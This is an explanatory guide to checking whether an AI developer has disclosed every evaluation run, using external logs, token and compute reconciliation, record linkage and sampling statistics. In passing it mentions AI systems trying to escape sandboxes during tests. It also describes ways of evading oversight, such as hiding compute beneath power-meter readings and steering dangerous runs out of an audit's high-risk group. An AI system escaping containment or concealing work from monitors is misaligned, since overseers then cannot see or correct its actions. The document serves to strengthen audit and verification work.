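A developer that delivers an outsider's log could change it first. Paragraph .10A of AS 1105, a financial auditing standard, addresses this risk for electronic information, such as cash receipts and purchase orders, that a company receives from outside and gives to its auditor. The auditor must test either the information or the company's controls over it.

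PCAOB's *Policy Statement Regarding Implementation of Paragraph .10A of AS 1105, Audit Evidence* (2025) allows auditors to skip the separate test if they conclude there is no more than a remote possibility of a change that would make the information unreliable. They must base that conclusion on the risk of misstatement, the importance of the information to the audit and the results of other procedures.

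An AI auditor should be cautious about applying this exception. A usage log is often a plain text file, so anyone can delete 200 lines in seconds, and a developer that has withheld runs has an obvious reason to do so. The test also matters more when the log is the main evidence of completeness.

Wirecard, a German payments company that collapsed in 2020, is a well-known example of outside confirmations going wrong. That June, the company disclosed in *Date for publication of annual and consolidated financial statements 2019 delayed* (2020) that its auditor, Ernst & Young (EY), could not obtain sufficient evidence for €1.9 billion in trust accounts, about a quarter of Wirecard's balance sheet. The company reported indications that the trustee, or the banks holding the trustee's accounts, had supplied "spurious balance confirmations" to deceive the auditor.

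Kahn (2020), in *If Ernst & Young auditors had done this one thing*, cites the Financial Times as reporting that between 2016 and 2018 EY relied on screenshots and documents from Wirecard and a trustee to verify money supposedly held at OCBC, a bank in Singapore, rather than obtaining evidence directly from the bank. OCBC later denied that Wirecard or the trustee had ever held an escrow account there. EY argued that the fraud was elaborate and that even the most robust procedures might not have uncovered it.

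Documents from inside the company were also suspect. The Irish Times' *Wirecard's former top accountant admits forging documents* (2022) reported that police had found evidence of forged papers that went to auditors at EY and at KPMG, which Wirecard had engaged for a special audit. The accountant denied any part in the wider fraud. Courts have not yet settled who was responsible for what. According to BTW Media, a Munich court voided the 2017 and 2018 accounts without deciding whether particular confirmations were forged. Heute's *Vor Wirecard-Urteil* (2026) gave 14 January as the expected date of the criminal verdict against the former chief executive and two co-defendants.

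Direct contact reduces the risk but does not remove it. Kahn recounts that in the earlier fraud at Parmalat, an Italian food company, the auditors sent a confirmation request to an address the company had given them, which belonged to one of its lawyers. In the Wirecard case, Inquirer Business' *BPI, BDO decry fabricated docs on Wirecard claims* reports that the governor of the Philippine central bank, citing a report from the bank BDO, said a BDO marketing officer had fabricated a certificate for EY. An auditor therefore needs to find the outside party's contact details independently and check that the person who replies has the authority to do so.

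Hiding test runs can be easier than inventing a bank balance. A bank can refute a letter about an account that does not exist, but when someone deletes entries from a log, the remaining entries are all true, so checking them does not reveal the deletion. The auditor therefore has to ask the cloud provider for the whole list, or at least for the number of entries and a fingerprint of the original export. If the developer's file has the same fingerprint, it has not changed since export. The auditor still has to check which accounts, dates and filters the export covered.

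If the company's records sit on another firm's platform, *Law at the Speed of AI* expects the company's auditor to require a service organisation controls report, which is another auditor's report on how the platform operator protects and processes its customers' data. This report gives a reason to trust the system that produced the records, but it does not show that a particular export is complete.

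### What gives an auditor access

An auditor without a regulator's powers mostly depends on contracts to obtain records. The developer can authorise its cloud provider, its model provider and any evaluation host to release specified records directly to the auditor, much as a company authorises its bank to answer an auditor's questions. The audit contract should name these records and who writes them before work starts. A company that the agent attacked or contacted has no such contract with the developer, so the auditor may have to approach it separately, and it can refuse.

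Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that would make such terms easier to specify, though the levels give nobody a legal right. At AAL-1, an audit lasts a few weeks to a few months, and the auditor tests the system through its programming interface and takes the company's statements largely at face value. Such an audit cannot detect intentional concealment. AAL-2 adds samples of training and testing logs and records of how the company allocated its computing power. This should allow the auditor to detect whether the company cherry-picked favourable results, if the samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving anyone.

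AAL-3 provides detailed logs and compute accounting, which tracks computing power to check that it was used as the company claims. With adequate accounting, the auditor could detect major undisclosed training runs, but a small batch of tests might fall below any agreed threshold. Only AAL-4 aims to detect selective disclosure by a determined company, using tamper-evident logging throughout the company's infrastructure and unannounced inspections. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 achievable immediately and expected AAL-2 to be ready by mid-year. They were uncertain about AAL-3 and AAL-4 and suggested 2027 at the earliest.

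The levels mainly concern what the audited company can open to inspection, so they cover a third party's records only if the company arranges access. Under the proposal, auditors should draw an adverse inference when a company refuses access without adequate justification, as financial auditing standards already provide. A developer that won't let its cloud provider release a usage log would then have to accept a weaker or qualified opinion.

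The EU AI Act's logging duties only partly fit this task. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to be capable of recording events automatically, and the Act also requires organisations that deploy these systems to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. These duties apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for the products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. A deployer's log is held outside the developer, so it could help an auditor check incidents or transcripts from actual use. But the Act's duty to keep logs doesn't give a private auditor the right to see them, and it doesn't cover a developer's internal test runs. Ghanem and Al-Bander add that Article 12 does not require logs to be tamper-evident, so an operator could comply with a log that it can rewrite.

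The European Commission has stronger powers over providers of general-purpose AI models, which underlie most chatbots and agents. Under Article 91, it can request documentation and any further information needed to assess compliance. Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model itself, request access through a programming interface or to the source code, and appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. These experts could see material that a private auditor could not. Both powers apply to the model's provider, so the Commission could use them to obtain the provider's copy of a cloud bill, but they do not oblige the cloud company to hand over the original. An evaluation under Article 92, like any replication, would not recover missing runs.

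Illinois's SB 315 requires audits of AI developers from 2028. Requiring a developer to undergo an audit does not by itself oblige its cloud provider or an evaluation host to respond to the auditor, so contractual access to their records would still be important.

### Confidentiality and ways around it

Even a willing provider may be unable to hand over a full log, because it can contain personal data, the names of other customers' projects, or prompts that reveal trade secrets. Most of this information isn't needed to check completeness. Zhao recommends that a second writer keep only the fields that the decision rule needs, with limits on access and retention. For checking whether runs are missing, those fields would often be the time, account, model version, run identifier and amount of use, with no conversation text.

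When the auditor does need the text, the developer can provide it under controlled conditions. Wijk and colleagues read raw transcripts on OpenAI's premises, while OpenAI kept the right to redact non-public information from the published findings. Brundage and colleagues also suggest secured devices for auditors and "clean teams", whose members see confidential material but take no part in decisions where that knowledge could create a conflict of interest. Secure hardware may eventually let an auditor run a computation on data without seeing it. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tested software for this with OpenMined, but only on small systems outside production.

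An auditor may be able to compare the developer's records with the cloud provider's without seeing readable identifiers. The developer and the provider can each replace every run identifier with its hash and send the hashes to the auditor. If the provider sends 1,200 hashes and the developer sends 1,000 that all match, the auditor can ask for the date, account and model version of the 200 unmatched entries, and the provider does not have to disclose the rest of its log.

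Plain hashes give little protection when identifiers are easy to guess. If runs are numbered 4,311 to 5,510, anyone can hash all 1,200 numbers and match each hash to its run. Adding a secret key that only the developer and the provider know prevents this. They must also write the identifiers in the same format, because one extra space changes the hash and makes a record look missing when it isn't. Hashed identifiers that relate to people can still count as personal data, so privacy law may still apply.

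The provider must take the identifiers from its own log. If it hashes a list from the developer instead, the auditor will compare the developer's list with itself, and the codes will match no matter how many runs are missing.

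## Comparing totals and matching records one by one

An auditor who has both the supplied set and an independent record of the runs can start by comparing their totals, which is quick and may show that something is missing. Matching the runs one by one takes longer, but it identifies the missing runs and catches errors that cancel out in a total.

### Balancing the totals

The number of runs is the best total to compare first. In the earlier example of 1,200 logged runs and 1,000 transcripts, the developer has to explain 200 runs, regardless of their length. The auditor can then compare the resources the runs used, which is less exact but can reveal other faults.

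| Total | What it can reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | Whole transcripts that are missing | Does not detect transcripts cut short |
| Tokens | Transcripts cut short, and missing runs when the log does not group calls into runs | The meter also counts hidden and repeated text |
| Accelerator-hours | Runs on the developer's own copy of the model | Chips sit idle or serve several teams at once |
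| Cost | Use of accounts that the developer did not list | Discounts, credits and price changes |

The calculation is the same for each total:

unexplained = metered total − supplied total − documented exclusions

The metered total comes from the independent record and the supplied total from the transcripts. Documented exclusions are amounts that the developer has accounted for without transcripts, such as runs whose files it lost. The auditor should test large exclusions, because an inflated one would hide a real gap.

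Suppose a provider's log gives only daily token totals, which add up to 20 billion tokens over a 20-day test. That is enough for 10,000 runs of 2 million tokens each. The developer supplies 9,800 transcripts containing 19.6 billion tokens and documents the loss of 100 more runs, or 0.2 billion tokens. The remaining 0.2 billion tokens, equivalent to 100 average runs, are unexplained. But a 1% metering error would also be 0.2 billion tokens, so there may be no missing runs. The same error could also hide 1,000 missing runs of 200,000 tokens each.

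The other terms have errors too. Suppose the standard errors are 200 million tokens for the meter, 98 million for the count of the transcripts and 40 million for the lost runs. If the errors are independent, the standard error of the remainder is the square root of the sum of their squares, or about 226 million. An auditor who raises an alarm only when the remainder exceeds two standard errors would ignore any gap smaller than about 226 average runs.

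Splitting the balance by day can make a gap easier to see. Each day of this test has about 500 runs and 1 billion tokens, so a 1% error is 10 million tokens, or five runs. If all 100 missing runs took place on one day, that day's remainder would be 20 times the error.

Someone who hid five runs every day would stay within the daily error, but the total for the whole test might still expose them. If the daily errors are random, they partly cancel and add up to about 45 million tokens over 20 days (10 million times the square root of 20), while the hidden runs add up to 200 million. Systematic errors don't cancel, so a meter that always reads 1% too high would overcount by 200 million tokens over the same period. The auditor cannot distinguish this from 100 missing runs without checking the meter against runs of known size.

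### The parallel with nuclear material

Nuclear inspectors use the same kind of balance to look for diverted material. The US Department of Energy's *Material unaccounted for*, a glossary entry, gives the equation for the remainder, or MUF:

MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

PB is the physical inventory at the start of the period, X is everything added, Y is everything removed, and PE is the physical inventory at the end. The part in brackets is the amount that should be there according to the records, and PE is the amount staff find.

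The Department of Energy expects a MUF of zero for material that staff can count as separate items, and treats any other result as a sign of a problem. It expects a nonzero MUF for bulk material, because of measurement uncertainty and the nature of the processing. Sandia National Laboratories' *MUF and SigmaMUF* explains that the balance is never exactly zero, even when nothing is lost, because of measurement error. Plants therefore usually set an alarm at two or three standard deviations.

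Runs are like countable items, so one extra run in the log needs an explanation. Tokens are more like bulk material, and a difference of 1 million in 20 billion does not need one. Runs already in progress when the period begins are the counterpart of opening inventory. If the auditor selects runs by start time, these runs are out of scope, but the meter still counts the tokens they use during the period. The auditor has to subtract those tokens from the meter's total and add any that in-scope runs used after the period ended.

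A small percentage of a large total can still matter. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Can nuclear fuel production in Iran and elsewhere be safeguarded against diversion* warns that dozens of bombs' worth of plutonium or highly enriched uranium could conceivably go missing undetected each year at some plants. It also says the response to discrepancies at plants in Japan and Europe was slow. A laboratory that processes trillions of tokens has a similar problem, because 1% of a trillion tokens is enough for 5,000 runs of 2 million tokens each.

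### Why token and cost totals differ

Billed tokens usually exceed the tokens in the transcripts even when no run is missing. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) explains that most major providers hide this text or show only a summary, but charge for all of it. One call in the paper used 2,624 reasoning tokens. If the visible answer had 400 tokens (an invented figure), the provider would bill for 3,024 output tokens, more than seven times the number in the transcript.

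The difference between the transcript's token count and the provider's can be larger for agents. A harness often sends the whole conversation with every call, and the provider counts that text again each time. If a conversation grows by 2,000 tokens per call, the transcript has 200,000 tokens after 100 calls, but the provider has counted about 10 million input tokens. Output tokens are a better basis for comparison because the provider counts each one only once. The auditor can subtract the provider's count of reasoning tokens from its output total, then compare the result with a count of the visible output made with the model's own tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens.

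The provider's figures may be wrong. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) describes how a provider could pad the hidden reasoning to charge more without improving the answer. *Token Inflation* (2026) tested three proposed methods of auditing token counts and showed how a dishonest provider could evade each one while inflating its counts. It concludes that independent verification requires tying the counts to trusted execution, in which protected hardware certifies the computation. An inflated count makes a complete set of records look incomplete, and it also lets a developer blame a real gap on the provider.

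Cost is an even less direct measure of the number of runs, since prices differ between models and many providers charge less for repeated input. Credits can also keep usage off a bill. Wijk and colleagues estimate that they used about $400,000 in free credits to analyse the Hugging Face attack, none of which would appear in a list of cash payments. The auditor should therefore ask for metered quantities before discounts and credits are applied.

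### How precisely auditors can account for computing power

If the developer runs its own model on rented chips, the auditor can compare computing use. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, propose that cloud providers calculate the use of each customer, so that regulators can check limits on access to US chips:

FLOP = peak FLOP per second × utilisation × active seconds × number of accelerators

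FLOP are floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps a chip performs. Utilisation is the share of its peak speed that a chip achieves. Eight accelerators with a peak of 10^15 operations per second, running for an hour at 40% utilisation, perform about 1.15 × 10^19 operations. The cloud provider would add up all the jobs and check the total against the accelerator-hours it billed.

For a completeness check, accelerator-hours are more useful than FLOP because the auditor can compare them without knowing utilisation. Avellar and Grunewald would allow a default utilisation figure when nobody has measured the real one, but if the default is 40% and the chips achieved 20%, the FLOP estimate is double the true amount. They also warn that a customer can spread its work across several providers. The developer's reported total could then match one provider's bill exactly while the missing runs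 are on another provider's bill.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar task called compute accounting, in which a verifier estimates the total computing done and checks that declared uses account for nearly all of it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) applies the method to negative claims, such as that a developer did not train a model above a certain size. If the declared work used all of the data centre's capacity, none was left for other work.

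One of the options that Baker and colleagues describe starts from the declared work and calculates how many chip-hours it explains:

chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × utilisation)

They recommend assuming high utilisation, so that a developer cannot gain hidden capacity by running its chips more efficiently than the verifier expects. This assumption can cause false alarms. For example, 3.6 × 10^21 operations on chips with a peak of 3.6 × 10^18 operations per hour would take 2,000 chip-hours at 50% utilisation and 2,500 at 40%. A verifier who assumed 50% would find 500 unexplained chip-hours in the records of an honest developer whose software reached only 40%. Actual utilisation can range from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the work, the hardware and the software.

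Declared operations can also differ from those the chips perform. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a training run declared at 10^25 FLOP in which the chips performed 1.5 × 10^25 because they recalculated some results to save memory. This mainly affects training. When a model is only answering prompts, as in a test, Baker and colleagues expect the two figures to be equal by default.

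The developer cannot use the machine to rewrite the readings of an electricity meter outside the chips. But Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, found that power readings alone limit hidden work only weakly. They measured Nvidia A100 chips and calculated an upper bound on the computation that could be hidden at a given power reading, as a share of the machine's capacity. If the verifier had only the meter and confirmation of the number format used for the declared work, the bound was 1.16. It can exceed one, a whole machine's capacity, because hidden work may use a simpler number format, in which the chip performs twice as many operations per second.

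Kimpson and colleagues also showed that part of this gap can be used in practice. The energy a chip needs for an operation depends partly on the numbers it processes, and in one common number format it varied by a factor of two. They ran the declared work on numbers that need less energy and used the energy saved for hidden work. Total energy use matched that of a run of only the declared work on numbers that need more energy, while the hidden work took up to 41% of the machine's capacity.

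The bound fell to 0.34 when the verifier could repeat the declared work on its own hardware, and to 0.059 with further restrictions on the hidden work and the state of the chip. Even the 0.34 bound assumes that the verifier can observe the chip's clock speed, which no deployable method yet allows. Without the clock speed, the bound stays near one. The measurements came from one chip model and its built-in energy counter, with a 5% allowance for meter error. The paper gives no bound for a whole data centre.

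Even a bound of 0.059 is coarse for test runs. If a machine could process 20 billion tokens during the test period, and each token took the same number of operations, the bound would leave room for 1.18 billion tokens, or 590 average runs. Meters inside the chips might be more precise. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests that they could track clock cycles, and Baker and colleagues expect on-chip features to eventually have the smallest margins of error, once researchers have solved serious security problems.

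### Preparing records for matching

A balance of zero does not prove that every run is there, because a missing transcript and a surplus one of similar length cancel out. An unexplained remainder does not show which run is missing. When a finding is ambiguous, Baker and colleagues suggest asking for clarification and then investigating the suspicious area more intensively. They note that the International Atomic Energy Agency often responds to such findings by repeating a plant's physical inventory, which is slow and expensive. The equivalent for test runs is to match them one by one, starting with the days or accounts that have the largest remainders.

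The auditor keeps the original files unchanged and cleans a copy, first grouping the calls in the provider's log so that each run has one row. Identifiers need a common format because "RUN-04352" and "4352" may refer to the same run. Spreadsheets can give two runs the same identifier, since they often delete leading zeros and round off numbers longer than 15 digits.

After converting all times to UTC, the auditor can measure the remaining clock difference using runs that have the same identifier in both sets of records. If the developer's start times are typically 42 seconds earlier than the provider's, the auditor can add 42 seconds to them before matching the other runs. Part of the difference may be a real delay, because the harness records the launch while the provider records the first call. A difference of exactly one hour suggests a time-zone or daylight-saving error. Clocks can drift,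 so the auditor should check the difference at the start and end of the period.

The fields used for matching are called keys, and they vary in strength:

- A run identifier is the strongest key if both parties recorded it when the run took place.
- A content hash works when both parties hold exactly the same text, but one redacted word changes it.
- The start time narrows the search, although a harness may launch dozens of runs in the same second.
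- The account excludes unrelated use but rarely identifies a single run.

Comparing every entry with every transcript quickly becomes impractical. With 10,000 entries and 10,000 transcripts, there are 100 million possible pairs. If the auditor compares only runs from the same account that started within ten minutes of each other, and the runs are spread evenly over 20 days, each entry has about seven candidate transcripts, which leaves about 70,000 pairs. But if the account is wrong or a clock is off by an hour, the true match will not be among the candidates. The auditor should search again for matches to any unmatched runs, using a different restriction, such as the same model and a similar number of tokens.

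Exact matching comes next. Two rows with the same run identifier normally match if their model, time and token count are also plausible. If two such rows have very different lengths, the auditor should still pair them and record the difference. The auditor should decide beforehand how large a difference to accept, such as 1% in token count.

### Scored matching

Matching runs that have no shared identifier requires a score that combines weaker evidence. Statisticians face the same problem with other data. *Probabilistic Record Linkage of Two Gun Violence Data Sets* (2025), for example, merged two collections of incidents with no common identifier. Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter published the standard method in 1969, and national statistical agencies are among its users, according to *Bayesian Record Linkage with Application to Chinese Immigrants in Raleigh-Durham (ChIRDU) Study* (2023).

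For each field, *m* is the probability that the two records agree if they describe the same run, and *u* is the probability that they agree if they describe different runs. Agreement adds log2(*m*/*u*) to the score, and disagreement adds log2((1 − *m*)/(1 − *u*)), which is usually negative. A field is useful when true matches nearly always agree on it and other pairs rarely do.

Here is an example with invented probabilities, for candidates that the auditor has already restricted by account and time:

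| Field | *m* | *u* | Weight if it agrees | Weight if it disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start within one minute | 0.95 | 0.10 | +3.25 | −4.17 |
| Same model version | 0.98 | 0.50 | +0.97 | −4.64 |
| Output tokens within 1% | 0.90 | 0.02 | +5.49 | −3.29 |

If all three fields agree, the score is 9.71, which means that this agreement is about 838 times (2^9.71) as likely for a true match as for a different run. If exactly one of seven candidates is the true match, the odds before looking at these fields are one to six. Multiplying by 838 gives odds of about 140 to one, a probability of 99.3%. If the token counts disagree and the other two fields agree, the score falls to 0.93 and the probability to about 24%.

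The auditor can estimate *m* from pairs already matched by identifier and *u* from candidate pairs known not to match. Adding the weights assumes that the fields are independent among true matches and among non-matches. Run time and token count break this assumption because long runs tend to use more tokens, so including both would count much of the same evidence twice.

*Analysis of Linked Files* (2024) describes the usual practice of setting two thresholds. Pairs scoring above the upper one count as links, pairs scoring below the lower one do not, and a person may review those in between. Choosing the thresholds involves judgement. The original method scores each pair separately, so it may link several transcripts to one log entry. A further step can choose the best set of one-to-one links.

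One-to-one matching works less well when runs are nearly identical. If a log contains eleven attempts at one task and the supplied set contains ten similar transcripts, the auditor may be unable to tell which attempt is missing, although the count still shows that one is.

A wrong link can hide a missing run by pairing its log entry with another run's transcript. Redaction increases this risk. *CVPL* (2026), a study of linking privacy-protected tables, found that the Fellegi-Sunter method makes too many links when fields have been removed or generalised, because it gives too much weight to the fields that still agree. In one of its tests, the method's top-ranked match was correct only 13% of the time. The auditor should therefore estimate *m* and *u* again for redacted transcripts and check a sample of the links by hand. The hand check also provides the error rates needed to correct any estimate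 of the missing share.

### Sorting what does not match

The auditor tries to match log entries with transcripts one by one. Each discrepancy is a record that appears only in the outside log, only in the supplied transcripts, or in both with different details. The table below continues the March test example with invented runs. The harness attached a run number to its calls, and the provider stored that number. Times are in UTC, and token counts cover visible output only.

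| Run | Provider's log | Supplied set | Result | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4311 | 1 March, 09:14; 41,000 tokens | 09:14; 41,000 tokens | Match | None needed |
| 4352 | 2 March, 11:20; 18,000 tokens | None | Outside record only | The storage system's error log confirms that the file was lost; documented exclusion |
| 4390 | 3 March, 15:02; 6,000 tokens, and 15:31; 39,000 tokens | 15:31; 39,000 tokens | First attempt in outside record only | An engineer had restarted the run; the developer finds and supplies the first transcript |
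| 4417 | 5 March, 10:05; 44,000 tokens | 10:05; 25,000 tokens | Matched but different | The export tool cut the file short; the developer exports it again |
| 4460 | 6 March, 13:40; 31,000 tokens | Two files with the same hash | Second copy in supplied set only | Duplicate; the auditor counts it once |
| 4588 | None | 8 March, 16:30; 37,000 tokens | Supplied set only | The run used a second account, whose log contains it |
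| No number | 9 March, 14:12; 3,000 tokens | None | Outside record only | The client identifier and job records show another team's experiment; out of scope |
| 4803 | 11 March, 17:25; 40,000 tokens | None | Outside record only | No explanation; stays on the list as missing |
| 5510 | None | 14 March, 23:58; 35,000 tokens | Supplied set only | The first call came at 00:01 on 15 March, and that day's log contains it |

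The transcript of run 4588 is present, but the run came from the second account, which the auditor did not know about and which could contain other runs that the developer never supplied. The auditor should request the full log for that account and repeat the comparison. An item that is only in the supplied set may be an invented run, but it may also show that the outside record is incomplete.

An explanation should rest on evidence beyond the developer's word. For run 4352, that evidence is the storage system's error log, and for the unnumbered call, it is the client identifier and the other team's records. The auditor should keep resolved items on the list with their explanations, because 50 separate "lost files" from the same afternoon may look different as a group.

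### Common false alarms

Retries often make a log look too long. When a connection fails, client software may repeat the call automatically, leaving two entries with the same prompt a few seconds apart. The earlier one usually has an error status and little or no output. Retries tend to cluster during outages. A retried call is still part of the original run, but a restart of the whole run counts as a new one.

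Some logging systems write an entry again if they do not receive confirmation that it was saved, which can make a complete set of records look incomplete. These duplicate entries share a request number or a content hash. Duplicates in the supplied set can instead hide missing records. A folder of 1,000 transcripts might contain only 990 different ones, so the auditor should count distinct hashes as well as files.

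If several people share an account, the unmatched entries may differ noticeably from the test runs, for example by being much shorter, following office hours or using instructions that appear in no transcript. A record of the client program or access key can show who made the entries. Without one, the auditor cannot tell, as with the fourth email in Zhao's State E.

Some records close to the first or last midnight of the period have no match because their counterparts fall just outside the dates requested. The auditor can avoid most of these mismatches by requesting an extra day of records at each end. A time-zone error, by contrast, shifts the times of runs throughout the period by the same number of hours.

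If the provider and the developer keep records for different lengths of time, runs older than a certain date will appear in only one set. Suppose the provider keeps its log for 30 days, the developer keeps transcripts for 90, and the auditor requests both on 10 April. The log then begins on 11 March, so every transcript from 1 to 10 March appears only in the supplied set. Those transcripts may be genuine, but the auditor cannot use the log to check whether others from those ten days are missing. If the developer has the shorter retention time, the older runs appear only in the log. Routine deletion should remove all runs of the same age and type, so it does not explain the missing runs if the developer still has the successful ones from the same days.

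### When identifiers or timestamps are missing

A complete set of transcripts can look incomplete if some have lost the fields that link them to the run log. Suppose the log contains 1,200 runs and the developer supplies all 1,200 transcripts, but the export removed the identifiers from 150 of them. Exact matching will find 1,050 pairs and leave 150 log entries and 150 transcripts unmatched.

The equal numbers suggest that the developer did not simply withhold 150 transcripts without altering anything else, since that would have left 150 unmatched log entries and no unmatched transcripts. Equal numbers do not prove that the set is complete, because someone could have replaced 150 transcripts with unrelated ones. The auditor can compare the two groups by date, model and token count, and then use scored matching to pair individual records.

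Missing timestamps make records harder to match. If 30 attempts at the same task used the same model and similar numbers of tokens, their start times may be the only way to tell them apart. Investigators can sometimes reconstruct times from other evidence. Wijk and colleagues did this for the Hugging Face attack, but warned that the results might contain small errors. The matching window should be wide enough to allow for such errors, but widening it also adds candidates and raises the risk of wrong links.

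Auditors will still be unable to match some records. In Zhao's State D, the firm had lost the server's log, and the agent's own entry also lacked a correlation identifier, a shared label that lets an auditor match entries from different systems. The auditor should list such runs separately from those known to have no transcript, and ask the developer to record the same identifier in every system's log from then on.

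## Estimating the missing share from a sample

When the log and the transcripts share run identifiers, software can match thousands of runs in minutes. Without shared identifiers, a person may have to read each log entry and search the transcripts for the same run. At ten minutes per run, tracing 10,000 runs would take about 1,700 hours, while tracing a sample of 300 would take 50. PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the US standard on audit sampling, covers applying a procedure to only some of the items to evaluate a characteristic of the whole. Here, the characteristic is coverage, the share of the population that the supplied set contains.

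### Drawing the sample

The auditor draws the sample from the independent record, as in any test of completeness. The run counts and match rates in the examples below are invented. Suppose a provider's log lists 10,000 runs in scope. This log is the sampling frame, the list from which the auditor draws items to trace. The auditor numbers the entries, has a program pick 300 at random, and looks for the transcript of each. If 285 of the 300 runs have a transcript, the matched share is 95%.

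The developer should hand over the whole set before learning which runs are in the sample. Otherwise, it could restore only the missing transcripts that the auditor will look for. If the full set is too large or too sensitive to hand over, the developer can first give the auditor a list of fingerprints, one for every transcript, and then supply the 300 transcripts the auditor chooses. A transcript whose fingerprint isn't on the list was not in the set.

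The auditor should not replace a hard-to-trace run with an easier one, because missing runs are the hardest to trace. The auditor can remove an entry from the sample for being another team's experiment, but only if there is evidence that it was.

The program should also pick individual runs, not whole days. Suppose 100 runs are missing, all from one day of a 20-day test with 500 runs a day. An auditor who matches all 1,500 runs from three randomly chosen days has a 15% chance of including that day. A random sample of 300 individual runs has a 95% chance of including at least one of the missing runs.

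### Putting an interval around the result

A different sample of 300 would probably give a slightly different matched share, so the auditor should report a range. The Clopper-Pearson interval is a standard choice. Statisticians call it exact because it uses binomial probabilities directly instead of approximating them with a bell curve. For 15 missing runs in a sample of 300, the 95% interval has these limits:

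- The upper limit is 8.1%. If that share of all runs were missing, a sample of 300 would have only a 2.5% chance of containing 15 or fewer missing runs.
- The lower limit is 2.8%. If that share were missing, a sample would have only a 2.5% chance of containing 15 or more.

Coverage of the log is therefore between 91.9% and 97.2%, which means that about 280 to 810 of the 10,000 runs have no transcript. With *x* missing runs in a sample of *n*, a spreadsheet can calculate the limits from the beta distribution:

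lower limit = BETA.INV(0.025, *x*, *n* − *x* + 1)

upper limit = BETA.INV(0.975, *x* + 1, *n* − *x*)

If *x* is zero, the lower limit is zero and the first formula does not apply. If every run in the sample is missing, the upper limit is 100%.

"95%" means that if many auditors drew samples in this way, at least 95% of their intervals would contain the true share. The actual proportion is usually somewhat higher, so the interval tends to be a little wider than necessary. The simpler bell-curve formula gives 2.5% to 7.5% in this example. It fails when the sample contains no missing runs, because the interval then shrinks to a single point at zero, as if the auditor had proved that nothing was missing.

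The binomial calculation treats each draw as independent, which is nearly true when the log is much longer than the sample. If the auditor draws 300 runs from a log of only 1,000, an interval based on the hypergeometric distribution is narrower because it accounts for drawing without replacement.

### When every sampled run has a transcript

Suppose the auditor finds all 300 transcripts. Transcripts for other runs may still be missing, but the auditor can estimate the largest plausible share. If a share *p* of the runs in the log lack transcripts, the chance of drawing 300 runs that all have them is (1 − *p*)^300. This chance falls to 5% when *p* is 0.99%, so the auditor can say with 95% confidence that no more than about 1% of the runs in the log lack transcripts.

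The rule of three is a shortcut for this calculation. If a sample of *n* contains no missing items, the upper limit on the missing share at 95% confidence is about 3/*n*. A sample of 300 gives 1%, and 600 gives 0.5%. The Clopper-Pearson formula above gives a slightly higher limit of 1.2% for 300 draws, because it allows only a 2.5% chance of error at each end. The auditor should state which limit the report uses.

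If 1% of 10,000 runs are missing, those 100 runs could change the pass rate by only about one percentage point, but they could include every run in which the system did something dangerous.

### The chance of finding a withheld run

If the developer withheld one transcript out of 10,000, a sample of 300 runs has a 3% chance of including that run. This is the sample size divided by the number of runs in the log. The chance rises when more transcripts are missing, because the auditor needs to draw only one of those runs to discover that the set is incomplete.

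With *k* missing runs among *N*, the chance that a sample of *n* contains none of them is approximately (1 − *n*/*N*)^*k*. The sample size that gives a 95% chance of including at least one is therefore about:

*n* = *N* × (1 − 0.05^(1/*k*))

| Missing runs among 10,000 | Chance that a sample of 300 includes at least one | Sample needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 9,500 |
| 2 | 6% | about 7,760 |
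| 10 | 26% | about 2,590 |
| 50 | 78% | about 580 |
| 100 | 95% | about 290 |

A sample of 300 runs estimates the missing share about as precisely in a log of a million runs as in one of 10,000. But the chance that it includes one particular run is 0.03% in the larger log, compared with 3% in the smaller one.

An auditor should therefore match every run when one missing transcript could change the conclusion, for example when the developer claims that the system never tried to escape its sandbox. The auditor should also match every run when the developer claims that the set contains all of them. Zhao's method for checking claims does not include sampling, but a sample with no gaps would not be enough for a verdict of "supported".

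### Giving high-risk runs more weight

When matching every run is too expensive, the auditor can match all the runs in a high-risk group and a sample of the rest. The auditor should choose the group using fields that the developer did not fill in, such as length, error codes or outside network traffic.

Suppose 400 of the 10,000 runs contacted an outside server. The auditor looks for all 400 transcripts and finds 380. The auditor also draws 300 of the other 9,600 runs and finds 294 transcripts, so 2% of that sample is missing. The estimated number of missing runs is:

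20 + (9,600 × 6/300) = 212

Estimated coverage is therefore 97.9%. Combining the two groups would give 674 matches out of 700, or 96.3%, which is too low because the auditor examined more runs from the group with more gaps. The 20 missing high-risk runs come from a full count, so they have no sampling error. The Clopper-Pearson interval for the missing share in the other group is 0.7% to 4.3%, so the total is between about 90 and 430 missing runs.

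This design will detect a missing high-risk run if the matching is accurate. A missing run from the other group has only a 3% chance of being in the sample, so the design depends on how well the auditor defines "high-risk". A developer who knows the selection rule may also be able to keep a dangerous run out of the high-risk group, for example by testing the same behaviour without network access.

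The missing runs in a sample may suggest where to look next. If nine of 15 missing runs come from the same afternoon, the auditor should match every run from that afternoon. These extra checks can find more missing transcripts, but the auditor should still calculate the interval from the random sample alone. The auditor chose the extra runs because they looked suspicious, so including them would make the missing share seem too high.

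### Correcting for matching errors

The matched share equals coverage only if the auditor makes no matching mistakes. Overlooked transcripts make coverage look too low, and links to the wrong transcript make it look too high.

Let *c* be the true coverage, *s* the chance that the auditor matches a run whose transcript is present, and *f* the chance of a false match for a run whose transcript is absent. The observed match rate, *r*, comes partly from runs that are present and partly from runs that are not:

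*r* = *cs* + (1 − *c*)*f*

Solving for coverage gives:

*c* = (*r* − *f*)/(*s* − *f*)

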